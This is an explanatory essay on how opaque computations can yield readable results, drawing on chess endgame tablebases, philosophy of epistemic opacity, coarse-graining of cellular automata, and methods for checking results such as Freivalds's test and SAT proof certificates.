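# How a computation no one can follow can still give a readable result

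## Reading a result, checking it and explaining it

An endgame tablebase is a database of chess positions with only a few pieces left on the board. It records each position's outcome under perfect play by both sides, and many versions also record how many moves the win takes. Complete tablebases now cover up to seven pieces, including kings, or about 424 trillion positions. The longest checkmate in them takes 549 moves, from a position where White is to move and has a king, queen and pawn against Black's king, rook, bishop and knight. *Haworth's Law* (Haworth, 2013) reported this figure from the team that computed the tables on the Lomonosov supercomputer in Moscow. It also gave the length as 1,097 plies, or moves by one side (549 by White and 548 by Black).

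A program finds the number by working backwards from checkmate. It lists every position with the given pieces and marks those in which Black is already in checkmate. It then marks the positions from which White can move into one of these, and next the positions in which every legal move by Black leads to a marked position. It repeats these two steps until it finds no new positions, recording how many plies each marked position is from mate. A capture or promotion changes the pieces on the board, so the program needs the tables for the resulting sets of pieces first. Lichess, a free chess server, says it also works backwards, from checkmates and known wins, to make its partial eight-piece tables.

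But nobody can say why the 549 moves work. The chess writer Tim Krabbé played through them and thought he could never understand at least 1,000 of the 1,097 plies. As a test, he suggested ordering the positions after Black's 100th, 200th, 300th, 400th and 500th moves by how close they are to the win. All five looked equally far from it to him, and Black's pieces seemed, if anything, freer after 400 moves than after 200.

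In many computations now, a person can read the result but cannot follow the process. The result is whatever the computation outputs, and the process is the whole sequence of steps that turned the inputs into that output. For example, a climate simulation produces a figure for sea level rise, and in late 2026 mathematicians faced a computer-checked proof of 17 million lines. The reader has three questions to answer, best taken in this order: what does the result mean, is it right, and how did the computation arrive at it?

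### Three questions about one checkmate

Any player can read "White mates in 549 moves", but many would take it to mean more than it does. According to ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* (2022), White promotes the pawn to a knight after six moves. A Lichess forum thread titled *mate in 549 lol* prints the closing moves, which show seven pieces still on the board at move 508. So for some 500 moves, neither side captures anything or moves a pawn. Tournament rules let a player claim a draw after fifty such moves, so Black could claim one around move 56, and the line that the table lists as a win would end in a draw in a tournament.

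Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, distinguishes a computation's output, what that output says about the model, and what scientists conclude about the real world. A climate simulation may produce the number 0.44, which is read as a statement that the sea in the model rises by 0.44 metres. Drawing a conclusion about the real sea is a further step. The chess figure has the same three layers: the number 549, the claim that White can force mate in chess without the fifty-move rule, and a conclusion about games that people play. The claim about chess without the rule can be true even if the conclusion about tournament games is false.

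The number also depends on what one counts. Marc Bourzutschky, a physicist who has computed many eight-piece endings, objects that captures or promotions at the start of a line can inflate a count to mate, as the six moves before the promotion do here. He prefers the distance to conversion, which restarts whenever the pieces on the board change. By that count the seven-piece record is 517 moves. His eight-piece record of 584 is also a count to conversion, so the like-for-like comparison is with 517, not with the older 549-move count to mate that ChessBase used when it called the gain modest.

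A person can check whether the figure is right without understanding any of the moves. If a position is a mate in 1,097 plies, then some move by White must lead to a position with the entry 1,096, and no move may lead to a faster win. A program can test every entry in the table against its neighbours in this way. The test is more reliable when the checking program is independent of the one that generated the table. Hurd and Haworth note in *Data Assurance in Opaque Computations* that the checking program for Eugene Nalimov's widely used tables shared 80% of its code with the program that had generated them, so a mistake in the shared code could pass through both. Agreement between separate computations is stronger evidence. Bourzutschky and Yakov Konoval announced their 517-move win in 2006, and the later Syzygy tables give 1,034 plies, also 517 moves, for their longest ending. Most players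 do neither check and rely on the tables' clean record.

The computation arrived at the figure by the backward method, which explains each of White's 549 moves in the same way: no other move leads to a quicker mate. That is true, but a player who meets a similar position without the table to consult can't use it. The player wants a reason in terms of chess, such as "drive the king to the edge" or "keep the rook off the seventh rank", which would also apply to positions the player has not looked up.

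### Opaque to whom?

Most philosophers of science who call a process "opaque" start from the definition in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009). A process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know everything in it that bears on whether to believe its result. It is essentially opaque to that person if human nature prevents them from ever knowing all of those things. Humphreys introduced the idea in a 2004 book. In a passage that Beisbart quotes from that book, he says simulations are opaque because most of their steps are not open to direct inspection and verification.

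Under this definition, opacity depends on the person and the time. A tablebase is almost entirely opaque to a chess player who has never heard of working backwards from mate, and less opaque to one who has read the paragraph above. San Pedro (2020), in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, argues that opacity comes in degrees, and tablebases support this. King and queen against king has roughly 40,000 positions. At one minute each, a person could go through them in about four months of full-time work, and any club player understands how the wins go. With seven pieces the method is the same, but one minute for each position adds up to some 800 million years.

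No one person can follow a good deal of ordinary science, but groups divide the work and somebody understands each part. Humphreys grants the parallel but thinks computation is different, since "no human or group of humans" can in practice reproduce or understand what the machine does. The practical obstacle is the amount of work. At one minute a position, all eight billion people on Earth, working without sleep, could get through the seven-piece tables in a little over five weeks. No group will ever do this, and even if one did, no individual would know the whole.

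The strongest claim is that no human could ever follow the computation. This is true of the steps, which are essentially opaque to any individual because no one lives long enough to go through 424 trillion entries. We don't know whether an explanation of the 549 moves is also permanently out of reach. Nobody, including Krabbé, has found one, but a short principle that sorts won from drawn positions in this ending may exist, and someone may find it. Humphreys allows for a similar change in simulation. If mathematicians found exact solutions to equations that only a computer can now approximate, the opacity between the model and its application would disappear.

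### The algorithm, the code and the run

Kathleen Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), distinguishes three things a person can know about a computation: the algorithm, the code that implements it, and the particular run, on its own hardware and data. Which of these a scientist needs depends on the task.

The algorithm for the seven-piece tables is widely known. Far fewer people know the code, and for the Syzygy tables the main one is its author, Ronald de Man. The run that generated the tables is even harder to know. Lichess' *7 piece syzygy tablebases are complete* outlines how Bojun Guo generated them in five months on two machines, one of which had 384 threads and more than a terabyte of memory. Halfway through, de Man rewrote part of the generator to speed up the tables without pawns, and he fixed other problems as they arose. Because the program changed during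 the run, someone who has read all of the final code still does not know which version produced a given table.

Mistakes have occurred at each of these levels, and Hurd and Haworth collected them. One program was written on the assumption that the winning side always makes the capture that ends a phase of play, so some of its depths were one ply too large. Anyone who understood the algorithm could have objected to this. Another program failed to record positions in which a side was already mated, in endings where the longest mate was a single move. This coding error spread to seven four-piece tables, 35 five-piece tables and many six-piece tables. Jonathan Schaeffer's team, which built similar tables for checkers, had faults in processors, memory and disks, and a compiler that silently used 32-bit arithmetic for 64-bit operations. Studying the algorithm or the team's own code would not have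 revealed these faults. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) makes the same point about simulations in general: a different machine, language or compiler can lead to different output.

The obstacles to following a process also differ in kind, and so do their remedies. The most familiar obstacle is the number of steps, and more time, more people or sampling the steps helps with that. Unfamiliar concepts are harder to deal with, because someone could patiently read every step and still not understand them. Humphreys borrows an example from the physicist Steven Weinberg, who imagined a computer that tracks every molecule in a glass of water. Its owner would have a mountain of computer tape and no way to recognise temperature or turbulence in it. Krabbé had the same problem with the 549 moves. He could see every move but lacked the ideas that would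 group them into plans. Missing records are worse in one respect, since neither patience nor better ideas can recover what nobody wrote down.

Much the same is true of inputs. The seven-piece chess tables take as input both the rules of chess and the six-piece tables. Hurd and Haworth describe a version of the rules in formal logic, without pawns or castling, that takes about 60 definitions, and a person can read these in an afternoon. But the six-piece tables hold almost four trillion positions, far too many to read.

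Other inputs are short enough to read but still hard to interpret. A stored depth may count either the moves to mate or the moves to the next capture or pawn move, and the file does not show which. A chess program that mistook one kind of table for the other would move its queen aimlessly and fail to capture an undefended piece. Ken Thompson, who built many of the early tables, counted depth as one less than is now usual for positions with White to move. This difference nearly caused a systematic error in the second edition of a book by the grandmaster John Nunn.

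An input can also be readable and clearly expressed but of unknown origin. One researcher computed several families of tables in files that carried no labels, so he had to keep them apart by managing his folders carefully. He made one mistake, which a verification run caught. Hurd and Haworth therefore want each file to contain a label that identifies it and to come with a statement of how its author produced it and what checks it has had. Without such a statement, a reader can still test a table's entries against the rules of chess. Losing the origin does more damage to a set of measurements or a collection of scraped text, because there are no rules to test it against.

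### Where the opacity comes from

Philosophers disagree about the source of opacity, partly because they use the word for different things. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, observes that some writers mean a property of the system, while others mean the situation of the people who face it.

Humphreys is among those who attribute the difficulty to human limits. He thinks the computations are too fast and too many for minds like ours, and that a different kind of knower might find them clear. *Against epistemic transparency in algorithmic science* quotes the passage in his 2004 book where he concludes that people must stop insisting on transparency in computational science. The tablebase is evidence for his view where the difficulty is the amount of computation, since a being that could hold 424 trillion positions in mind would have no trouble with the steps.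 It might also see patterns in the 549 moves that a grandmaster misses, though there may be none.

Newman (2016) rejects this diagnosis in *Epistemic opacity, confirmation holism and technical debt*. He argues that any opacity in simulations comes from developers who neglect good software engineering and so build up "technical debt", the extra work that earlier shortcuts cause for later users. The history of chess tables has many examples of such poor workmanship, including unlabelled files, a checker that shares most of its code with the program it tests, and numbers whose meaning the user must guess. Competent engineers know how to avoid these failures, and they can go much further. In the experiment that Hurd and Haworth report, the experimenters encoded the rules of chess in HOL4, a program that accepts a proof only if every step obeys the laws of logic, and formally proved that every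 entry in their four-piece tables follows from those rules.

If someone did the same for seven pieces, the 549-move mate would be beyond reasonable doubt, but Krabbé would understand it no better. So Newman's account applies much better to whether the result is right than to why the moves work. His paper deals with scientific simulations, where the two questions are harder to separate because a modeller who does not understand a program's behaviour often cannot tell a discovery from a bug.

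Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, accepts that many cases of opacity result from somebody's lack of skill, bad practice or human nature, but argues that in others the knower's limits neither cause nor explain the opacity, and improving the knower would not reduce it. The missing records of a tablebase run may well be an example. If nobody noted which version of the generator made a table, or if a memory fault changed a value and left no trace, an investigator with unlimited intelligence would be no better off than anyone else. Newman could reply that a better-run project would have kept the records, which is true of the version numbers but less convincing for the memory fault.

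The length of the mate is a more doubtful case for Alvarado. Haworth remarks that the rules of the game have already determined the deep wins, whether or not anyone computes them. In that sense, the 549 moves are a fact about chess. But length alone doesn't make a line opaque, since counting from one to 549 takes as many steps and puzzles nobody. The mate is opaque because it is long and has no pattern that people recognise, and whether they recognise a pattern depends partly on them.

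Beisbart focuses more on the definition of opacity than on its source. He finds Humphreys's definition unclear because it doesn't specify what counts as an element of the process or what it takes to know one. The tablebase illustrates the problem. If we describe the computation coarsely, as a series of backward passes, there are about 1,100 of them, one for each ply of the longest win. A person could read a list of the passes with the number of positions each one settled, so the process would not be opaque. If we describe it finely, as single look-ups in memory, nobody could know them all, but it is hard to maintain that each look-up matters to whether one should believe the result.

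In 2018, Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed a revised definition. As Beisbart summarizes it, a process is opaque if people cannot check its correctness by hand. This removes the dilemma, because people cannot check the whole seven-piece computation by hand, however it is divided. Beisbart still thinks the definition is too narrow, and proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and to understand why its outcomes arise.

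Beisbart's proposal ranks chess tables correctly. It makes king and queen against king barely opaque and the 549-move ending very opaque, even if every entry had a formal proof. But someone who calls a computation opaque in his sense may mean either that its correctness is in doubt or that it is certainly correct but baffling, and these problems call for different work. It is safer to use "opaque" as Humphreys did, for steps that a person does not know and that bear on whether to believe the result, and to say explicitly when an explanation is missing.

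## Why a computation nobody can follow can give a readable result

The entry "mate in 549" is easy to read because the people who wrote the tablebase program decided in advance that every entry would be a number. Other results are readable because they report an average over many small events, because the process follows a simpler rule at a larger scale, or because a separate program puts the output into words. A result may be readable for several of these reasons at once. Each reason supports a different conclusion about the process, so it helps to know which ones apply.

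### The question fixes the form of the answer

The answer to a yes-or-no question takes up one bit, however much work goes into finding it. Conway's Game of Life, for example, runs on a grid of live and dead cells. At each step, a dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes alive, a living cell with two or three living neighbours survives, and all other cells die or stay dead. Whether a starting pattern will eventually die out is a yes-or-no question, yet *Explaining Emergence* (Zwirn, 2023) points out that no algorithm can answer it for every pattern.

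Such an answer is readable because someone chose a question that allows only a few simple answers. Flipping a fair coin would also give a "yes" or "no" and be right half the time, so a clear "yes" is no evidence that the process was simple or that it worked. The form of the answer can also hide a fault in the question. A table that allows only win, draw and loss has no separate entry for a position that White wins in theory but only draws under tournament rules, so it will list the position as one of the three.

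### Averages are steadier than the events behind them

Nobody can predict a single toss of a fair coin, but the share of heads in a million tosses is almost certain to be close to one half. Each toss has a variance of 1/4. If the tosses are independent, their variances add up to 250,000, so the standard deviation is √250,000 = 500 heads, or 0.05% of the tosses. If a hundred people each tossed a fair coin a million times, about 95 of them would get between 49.9% and 50.1% heads.

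Gases behave in a similar way. *Prediction* (2010) describes how each molecule of air in an office follows a chaotic path that becomes unpredictable after a few collisions, while the air's overall pressure, volume and temperature obey the ideal gas law.

This requires the events to be largely independent as well as numerous. Suppose the million coins come in bundles of 100, and all the coins in a bundle land the same way. Then there are only 10,000 independent tosses, and the standard deviation is ten times larger. If every coin copies the first, the share of heads is either zero or one.

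An average can be steady and still be wrong. Over many tosses, a coin that lands heads 51% of the time gives a share of heads near 0.51 as reliably as a fair coin gives one near 0.50. When a simulation produces the same figure in a thousand runs with different random numbers, the figure doesn't depend on those numbers, but it may still depend on a wrong assumption common to every run.

An average can also be easy to read and still leave out what one needs to predict what happens next. Suppose each car on a half-full circular road moves forward one place if the place ahead is empty. If cars and gaps alternate, every car moves. If the cars stand in pairs with two gaps between pairs, only the front car of each pair moves. The density is the same in both cases, so it isn't enough to predict how many cars will move next.

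### Descriptions that need no outside detail

A coarse description is closed if you can work out its next state from its present state, without any of the detail it leaves out. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from ordinary computers. When a program runs the command c = a + b, the value of c depends on a and b, not on what individual electrons in the transistors are doing. Engineers built the machine to work this way, so a programmer can follow the program without knowing anything about the electrons.

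Rosas and colleagues ask when processes that nobody designed also have such a level. *Emergence* (2025) puts their main condition in plain words: an observer who wants to predict the large scale gains nothing from extra information about the small scale. (Whether the description still holds when someone deliberately changes the system is a further question.)

Closed descriptions are most useful when the detailed process has no shortcut. Stephen Wolfram calls such a process computationally irreducible, meaning that no method of finding its detailed outcome is substantially shorter than running it. He writes in *A New Kind of Science* that one can have all the information needed to work out what such a system will do and still have to perform almost as many steps as the system itself. If this were true of every description of the system, coarse as well as detailed, nobody could predict anything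 about it faster than by running it.

The standard test case for this is the cellular automaton, which John von Neumann and Stanislaw Ulam invented in the 1940s. The simplest kind is a row of cells, each either white (0) or black (1). At every step, each cell's new colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of colours, and a rule must give a new colour for each, so there are 2⁸, or 256, of these "elementary" rules. Wolfram numbered them from 0 to 255 by reading each rule's eight new colours as a binary number.

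Some of these rules give stripes or regular nested triangles. Others, such as rule 30, produce patterns that look random, and nobody has found a fast way to predict them in detail. But it is hard to prove that no shortcut exists. In *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, Zwirn and Delahaye (2011) strictly defined computational irreducibility and proved that if a system satisfies the definition, its nth state cannot be computed faster than by simulation. In 2023 Zwirn wrote that nobody had yet proved that any function satisfies the definition.

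### Working the test by hand

To coarse-grain an automaton is to replace its detailed state by a simpler one through a fixed rule that treats many detailed states as the same. The coarse description is closed if two routes always lead to the same place. On one route, a person runs the detailed automaton for some number of steps, say T, and then simplifies. On the other, the person simplifies first and then runs a simple rule for one step. In symbols, with f for the detailed rule, P for the simplification and g for the simple rule, the test is

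P(fᵀ(x)) = g(P(x)) for every starting state x.

If this holds for one step from every starting state, it holds for any number of steps, so someone who only wants the coarse picture never needs to run the detailed computation.

In Rule 90, each new cell is the sum of its two neighbours modulo 2, so it is black if exactly one of them is black. If five adjacent cells start with values a, b, c, d and e, then after one step the cell at b is a + c and the cell at d is c + e. After two steps, the cell at c is (a + c) + (c + e), which equals a + e because 1 + 1 counts as 0 and the two copies of c cancel.

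So after two steps each cell is the sum of the cells two places to its left and right. If we keep only every second cell and look only at every second step, those two cells become the nearest neighbours, and the kept cells follow rule 90 exactly. This view is closed because the omitted cells, which form another copy of rule 90, have no effect on the kept cells at those steps.

Now group the cells in pairs instead, again look at every second step, and call a pair black if either of its cells is black. By the calculation above, the two cells of the middle pair are the sums of the corresponding cells in the pairs on either side. Two cases are enough to settle the matter:

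| Left pair | Right pair | Coarse view before | Middle pair two steps later | Coarse view after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0) | (1,0) | black, black | (0,0) | white |
| (1,0) | (0,1) | black, black | (1,1) | black |

The two cases look the same in the coarse view before the two steps, but they differ afterwards. The coarse view is therefore not closed, because no rule that uses only the colours of the pairs can be right in both cases.

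There are seven ways to sort the four possible pairs into two colours. Three are closed: keep the first cell of the pair, keep the second, or record whether the two differ. The other four each single out one kind of pair, and they are not closed. One of these four records whether the pair contains any black, which is perhaps the most natural question to ask of a pair.

The closed view also gives a shortcut. Applying it repeatedly shows that after 4, 8 or 16 steps a cell is the sum of the two cells 4, 8 or 16 places away, and likewise for every power of two. One million is the sum of seven powers of two, so the colour of a cell after a million steps is the sum of just 128 starting cells, whereas working it out step by step would take about 500 billion updates. Rule 90 is therefore computationally reducible. Wolfram Science, the website that carries Wolfram's book, describes all repetitive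 or nested behaviour this way.

The view that fails is just as easy to read. One can colour the pairs of cells in a rule 90 pattern at any moment and look at the picture, but one cannot work out the next picture from it. A readable result therefore does not show that the process has a closed description at the scale of the result.

### The search through 256 rules

Israeli and Goldenfeld applied the test to all 256 elementary rules in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), and extended the work in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006). They grouped the cells into blocks of N, ran the detailed rule N steps at a time, and tried to merge block patterns in a way that passed the test exactly. A block's state after N steps depends only on that block and its two neighbours, so a computer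 can check every case.

Finding a simplification is hard because there are so many possible ones. With two colours there are 14 for blocks of two cells, 65,534 for blocks of four and more than four billion for blocks of five. Israeli and Goldenfeld tried every two-colour simplification up to blocks of four. They also used a second method, which tried to lose as little detail as possible. They treated two block patterns as the same and checked the test. Wherever it failed, they merged the two outcomes that disagreed and checked again, until either the test held or every pattern had become one colour. If a block size allows a closed description, this method will find one when it starts from every possible pair.

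Israeli and Goldenfeld found closed descriptions for 240 of the 256 elementary rules. The other 16 are rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and the versions of each with left and right swapped, black and white swapped, or both. They did not know whether these 16 have no closed description or whether their computers were too slow to find one. *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata* (Song and Grochow, 2020) later checked all maps from one elementary rule to another for blocks of up to seven cells. It found 56 that the earlier complete search had missed, but none for any of the 16.

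Rule 146 is one of the best successes because its fine pattern looks random but its coarse rule is very simple. In rule 146, a black cell stays black only if both its neighbours are black, and a white cell turns black only if exactly one neighbour is. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells in threes and called a group black only if all three cells were black. The groups then follow rule 128, in which a cell is black only if it and both its neighbours were black in the previous step.

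The reason can be worked out without a computer. Suppose a row of three black cells has just appeared and its middle cell was white one step earlier. That cell must have had one black neighbour. But a black cell with a white cell beside it turns white, so the row would not be all black now. The middle cell must therefore have been black already, and because it stayed black, both its neighbours were black too. The same reasoning applies to those neighbours, so three black cells can come only from five, five only from seven, and seven only from nine. A group of three is therefore black after three steps exactly when it and the groups on either side were all black at the start. Solid black regions shrink at a steady rate, regardless of the random-looking pattern around them.

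Rule 184 is the simple model of one-lane traffic used for the half-full road above. When its cells are grouped in pairs, they have a closed description in three colours, which stand for empty road, flowing traffic and jams, although the colour for flowing traffic also appears at the edges of jams. This coarse description keeps what a driver would want to know, but rule 184 was not difficult to understand without it.

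### Rule 110

Rule 110 drew the most attention. *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation* (Cook, 2009) describes it in one sentence: a 0 becomes 1 if the cell to its right is 1, and a 1 becomes 0 if both its neighbours are 1. Cook had already proved that, with a suitable starting row, this rule can emulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and so can perform any computation.

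Israeli and Goldenfeld treated that as proof that rule 110 is irreducible. In 2006 they explained that, for lack of a better choice, they were using "irreducible" to mean "undecidable". A process is undecidable if there are questions about it that no algorithm can always answer. By Zwirn's stricter definition, the irreducibility of rule 110 is still unproved, though there is strong evidence for something close to it. *The complexity of small universal Turing machines* (2011) reports that, if a widely held belief in computer science is true, even a very large number of processors working in parallel could not predict rule 110 dramatically faster than running it step by step, though smaller speedups are still possible.

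Israeli and Goldenfeld found two kinds of coarse description. One merges block patterns that have the same future. With blocks of six cells, two of the 64 patterns can be treated as one, and with blocks of twelve, merging reduces the 4,096 patterns by 1,131. This loses nothing that affects later steps, so the coarse rule keeps all the long-run behaviour of rule 110 and is no more predictable. They also noticed that many block patterns never occur after the first few steps. Leaving these out shrinks the look-up table for blocks of 21 cells to about 3% of its full size, which reduces the work by a constant factor, but the steps must still be carried out. Wolfram Science cautions that a rule that executes several steps at once may save no effort, because the larger rule is itself more complicated.

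The other kind leads to rule 0, which is completely predictable because it turns every cell white in one step. This kind works because rule 110 can never produce the row 01010. Under rule 110, a new 0 comes only from 111, 100 or 000. From the left, the first two digits require the cells above the second and third digits to differ in colour. The 0 in the middle then requires the cells above the third and fourth digits to be white, and the 1 after it requires the cell above the last digit to be black. But a black cell with a white one on its left never produces a 0, so the final 0 is impossible.

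Rule 110 can be simplified by grouping its cells into blocks of five and treating a block as black if it reads 01010 and white otherwise. After the first step every block stays white, which rule 0 describes perfectly. The only prediction is that no block will read 01010 after that step, and Israeli and Goldenfeld themselves call the outcome predictable, "however trivial". *Prediction* doesn't mention this triviality when it reports that rule 110 "becomes relatively simple and predictable" at the right scale.

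### Why coarser scales make success likelier

Using blocks of two cells and two coarse colours, Israeli and Goldenfeld found closed descriptions for about a third of the elementary rules. That is surprisingly many, since a closed description has to satisfy a huge number of conditions at once. A block of two cells has four possible patterns, so they also tried random rules for automata with four colours. Only about one in 16 million of those had a closed two-colour description.

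Israeli and Goldenfeld start from the fact that a rule for blocks is not random. The full table for blocks of ten cells has more than a billion entries and fills over ten billion bits, yet a short program can generate it from the eight bits of the original rule. The table's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it, is therefore tiny compared with its size. As the blocks grow, the table gets longer while the program stays about the same length, so the table becomes more regular. They conjecture that these regularities make closed descriptions possible.

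They had experimental evidence but no proof. In one experiment, they took 10,000 rules for each combination of block size and number of colours and counted those with at least one block pattern that could never appear. The share of such rules approached 100% as the blocks grew. In another, they generated rules whose tables varied in regularity and looked for closed two-colour descriptions. They found these more often for rules with more regular tables, even when they allowed only simplifications that divide the patterns equally between the two colours.

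The first experiment is weaker evidence than it looks, because a simplification that singles out an impossible pattern only maps the automaton to rule 0, as happens with rule 110. The second experiment is better evidence because its equal division excludes such simplifications. However, it used artificially regular rules instead of the block versions of actual automata. A regular table doesn't guarantee simple behaviour either, since rule 110 has a table of only eight bits and can compute anything computable.

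### What the trivial cases do to the result

An obvious objection to the figure of 240 is that the test is too easy to pass. Any process passes if every state is called white. Israeli and Goldenfeld excluded that case, as did Song and Grochow, but neither pair excluded maps to rule 0 that only mark an impossible pattern. Of the 56 maps Song and Grochow added, 32 lead to rule 0 or its all-black counterpart, rule 255.

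The total of 240 successes does not measure how often complicated behaviour has an informative simple description. Of the 256 elementary rules, 226 have some pattern that can never appear after the first step, so each of them must coarse-grain to rule 0 once the blocks are long enough to contain that pattern. The other 30 can produce every pattern. They are seven additive rules like rule 90, the seven rules obtained by reversing every output of these, and the 16 rules on which the search failed. The successes are therefore exactly the 226 rules with an impossible pattern plus the 14 in the additive family. Many of the 226 may also have better coarse descriptions, as rules 146 and 184 do.

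Rosas and colleagues offer a way to rule out the most trivial cases. They group all histories of the coarse process that lead to the same predictions for its future. If there is only one group, the past makes no difference to the future, and the coarse process performs no meaningful computation. This test rules out a view that shows only one colour. It also rules out a view that keeps only random noise, even though noise is technically closed (knowing the rest of the system doesn't help predict it).

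No such screen can test whether a description keeps what its reader wants to know. Israeli and Goldenfeld give an example in which each cell holds a letter and a digit. The letters follow rule 110, the digits follow rule 128, and neither affects the other. A description that keeps only the digits is closed, predictable and not empty, but it is useless to anyone who asked about the letters. Rule 146 has a milder form of the same problem. From a random start, a group of three is black with probability 1/8. That probability falls to 1/512 after one coarse step and 1/32,768 after two. The coarse picture is correct but almost entirely white, while the random-looking activity continues in the individual cells.

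*Renormalized Cellular Intelligence* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, working manuscript, October 2026) shows how a closed description can spoil a measurement, in this case of how much a group of units gains by communicating. In its example, some units observe a noisy version of one number, others observe a noisy version of a second, and the task is to say whether the two numbers have the same sign. Merging units that observe the same number can preserve both the dynamics and the gain. But a merged unit that receives both kinds of observation can attempt the task alone, so the measured benefit of communication can disappear even when the reduced dynamics are exactly closed.

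Most coarse descriptions in science are not exactly closed. *Cellular Automata* (2026), a review of the field, notes that successful coarse-graining often has to match correlations between cells as well as averages. For example, from a random start with half the cells black, the expected share of black cells stays at one half under both rule 90 and rule 204. Rule 90 changes cells and rule 204 never does, so the average alone can't distinguish them. Errors also add up over time. Wu and colleagues derive a bound in which an error of at most e per coarse step can grow to m times e after m steps, so an error of 0.1% per step could reach 10% after a hundred steps.

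A process with no shortcut for predicting its details can still be easy to predict at a coarse scale. The automaton of letters and digits shows this without any search. Israeli and Goldenfeld also found a less contrived example. Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik had built a 14-colour automaton that can emulate every other automaton, leaving some entries of its rule table open. When those entries are filled in suitably, the automaton has a closed four-colour description in which nothing ever changes. This description records three kinds of lasting structure and leaves out the more complicated activity.

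These results don't give reason to expect that a given opaque computation has a simple level at which a person could follow it. Nobody has found such a level for rule 30. Where closed descriptions do exist, the method finds them by trial and error and needs the detailed rule, so a reader who has only the result cannot use it.

### A translator may supply the readability

A computation may also produce unreadable output that another program translates. A weather model outputs numbers for points on a grid, and an app turns them into "rain from four o'clock". A chess tablebase stores compressed codes, and the program that reads them prints "White wins". Language models increasingly do this translation, and they can put almost any output into fluent sentences.

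In these cases, the clarity of the sentence is evidence about the translator. We can test this by giving the translator random numbers in the format it expects. If it still writes "rain from four o'clock", a sensible sentence does not show that the model's output was sensible. Even a faithful translator will put a misunderstanding into good English, so a chess program that mixes up the two kinds of depth count will still report its mate clearly.

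A translator that receives only the final output is also limited in what it can pass on. Wu and colleagues rely on the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem that processing a signal cannot increase the information it carries about its source. If a translator receives only the figure "549", nothing it writes can contain more information about that particular run than the figure did. It may add general claims about chess endings, drawn from its training or from rules its programmers gave it, and many of these may be true. But if it explains how the machine reached the figure, it supplies the extra detail itself, and even a fluent explanation may describe a different process from the one that ran.

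## Checking a result without following the computation

A reader can often check whether a result is right without following any of the steps that led to it. But proving that an answer is right is different from proving that a specified program produced it from specified inputs. A student may copy the correct answer to a sum without working it out, and a tax program that uses last year's rates may run correctly and still give the wrong bill.

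The simplest check is to run the computation again. This takes as much computing as the first run and catches a temporary memory fault, but it repeats any mistake in the program. Stronger checks differ in how much work they take and in what the reader still has to trust.

### A random test for a matrix product

In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to check the product of two matrices that takes much less computation than multiplying them. To check a claim that AB = C, the checker picks a random vector r of zeros and ones, computes Br, multiplies the result by A, and compares the resulting vector with Cr. If C is right, the two vectors always agree, because A(Br) = (AB)r.

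Take A = [[1,2],[3,4]] and B = [[5,6],[7,8]], writing each matrix row by row. The true product is [[19,22],[43,50]]. Suppose the supplied C has 51 in place of 50. There are only four possible vectors:

| r | Br | A(Br) | Cr | Exposes the error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,1) | (6,8) | (22,50) | (22,51) | yes |
| (1,0) | (5,7) | (19,43) | (19,43) | no |
| (1,1) | (11,15) | (41,93) | (41,94) | yes |
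| (0,0) | (0,0) | (0,0) | (0,0) | no |

The vector (1,0) misses the error because it multiplies the column with the wrong entry by zero.

A false product of any size fails the check at least half the time. If C is wrong, then AB − C has a nonzero entry d, say in column j. With every other entry of r fixed, changing entry j from 0 to 1 changes the entry of (AB − C)r in the same row as d by exactly d, so at least one of the two choices gives a nonzero result and exposes the error. A false product therefore passes twenty independent trials with probability at most 1/2²⁰, or one in 1,048,576.

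For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, the school method takes a trillion multiplications. Twenty trials take at most six billion, because each trial multiplies a matrix by a vector three times. The reader still has to trust that the arithmetic is exact and that the supplier could not predict r. Someone who knew that r would be (1,0) could put anything in the second column of C without failing the check.

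"One in a million" is the chance that a false product passes, not the chance that a product that has passed is false. If a supplier sends only false products, every one that passes is false. A pass also doesn't show how the supplier found C, which could have come from a slow program, a clever new algorithm or a lucky guess.

### A one-line answer with a 200-terabyte proof

Freivalds's test relies on the algebra of matrices, and most results have no such shortcut. The computation can instead produce a certificate, extra data that lets a simple procedure confirm the result.

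*Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) gives a very large proof about Pythagorean triples, which are sets of three whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. The mathematician Ronald Graham had offered $100 for settling whether the whole numbers can be split into two groups so that neither contains a complete triple. They can't, because no such split exists for the numbers from 1 to 7,825, although one does exist for the numbers from 1 to 7,824.

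The certificate for 7,824 is a split that works, which a program can check in a second. No split works for 7,825, so there is no example to show, and no computer can check every possible split one at a time, because the number of splits has 2,356 digits.

Heule and colleagues used a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions. Each number has a variable that is true if the number is in the first group. Each of the 9,472 triples adds two conditions, that its numbers are not all in the first group and that they are not all in the second. The program divided the problem into a million cases and ruled out every one. This took about 35,000 processor hours, or two days on 800 cores. They had expected to need some 300,000 hours with the standard settings, so they tuned several constants by hand. The proof can be checked without knowing why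 the new constants worked.

While it searches, the solver writes down a proof, a long list of statements. A typical statement might be that certain numbers can't all be in the first group. The checker assumes that they are and follows the forced moves. If 3 and 4 are in the first group, 5 has to go in the second, which may force another number into the first, and so on. If the forced moves put a whole triple in one group, the assumption was wrong, so the checker accepts the statement and may use it to check later ones. The last line of the proof is a contradiction reached without any assumption, so no split can exist.

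The format, called DRAT, also allows some statements that don't follow from the earlier ones, as long as they can't rule out every solution. For example, Heule and colleagues placed 2,520 in the first group. This is safe because swapping the two groups turns any solution with 2,520 in the second group into one with 2,520 in the first. The checker tests each such statement by a fixed rule, without searching or guessing, so it can be much simpler than the solver.

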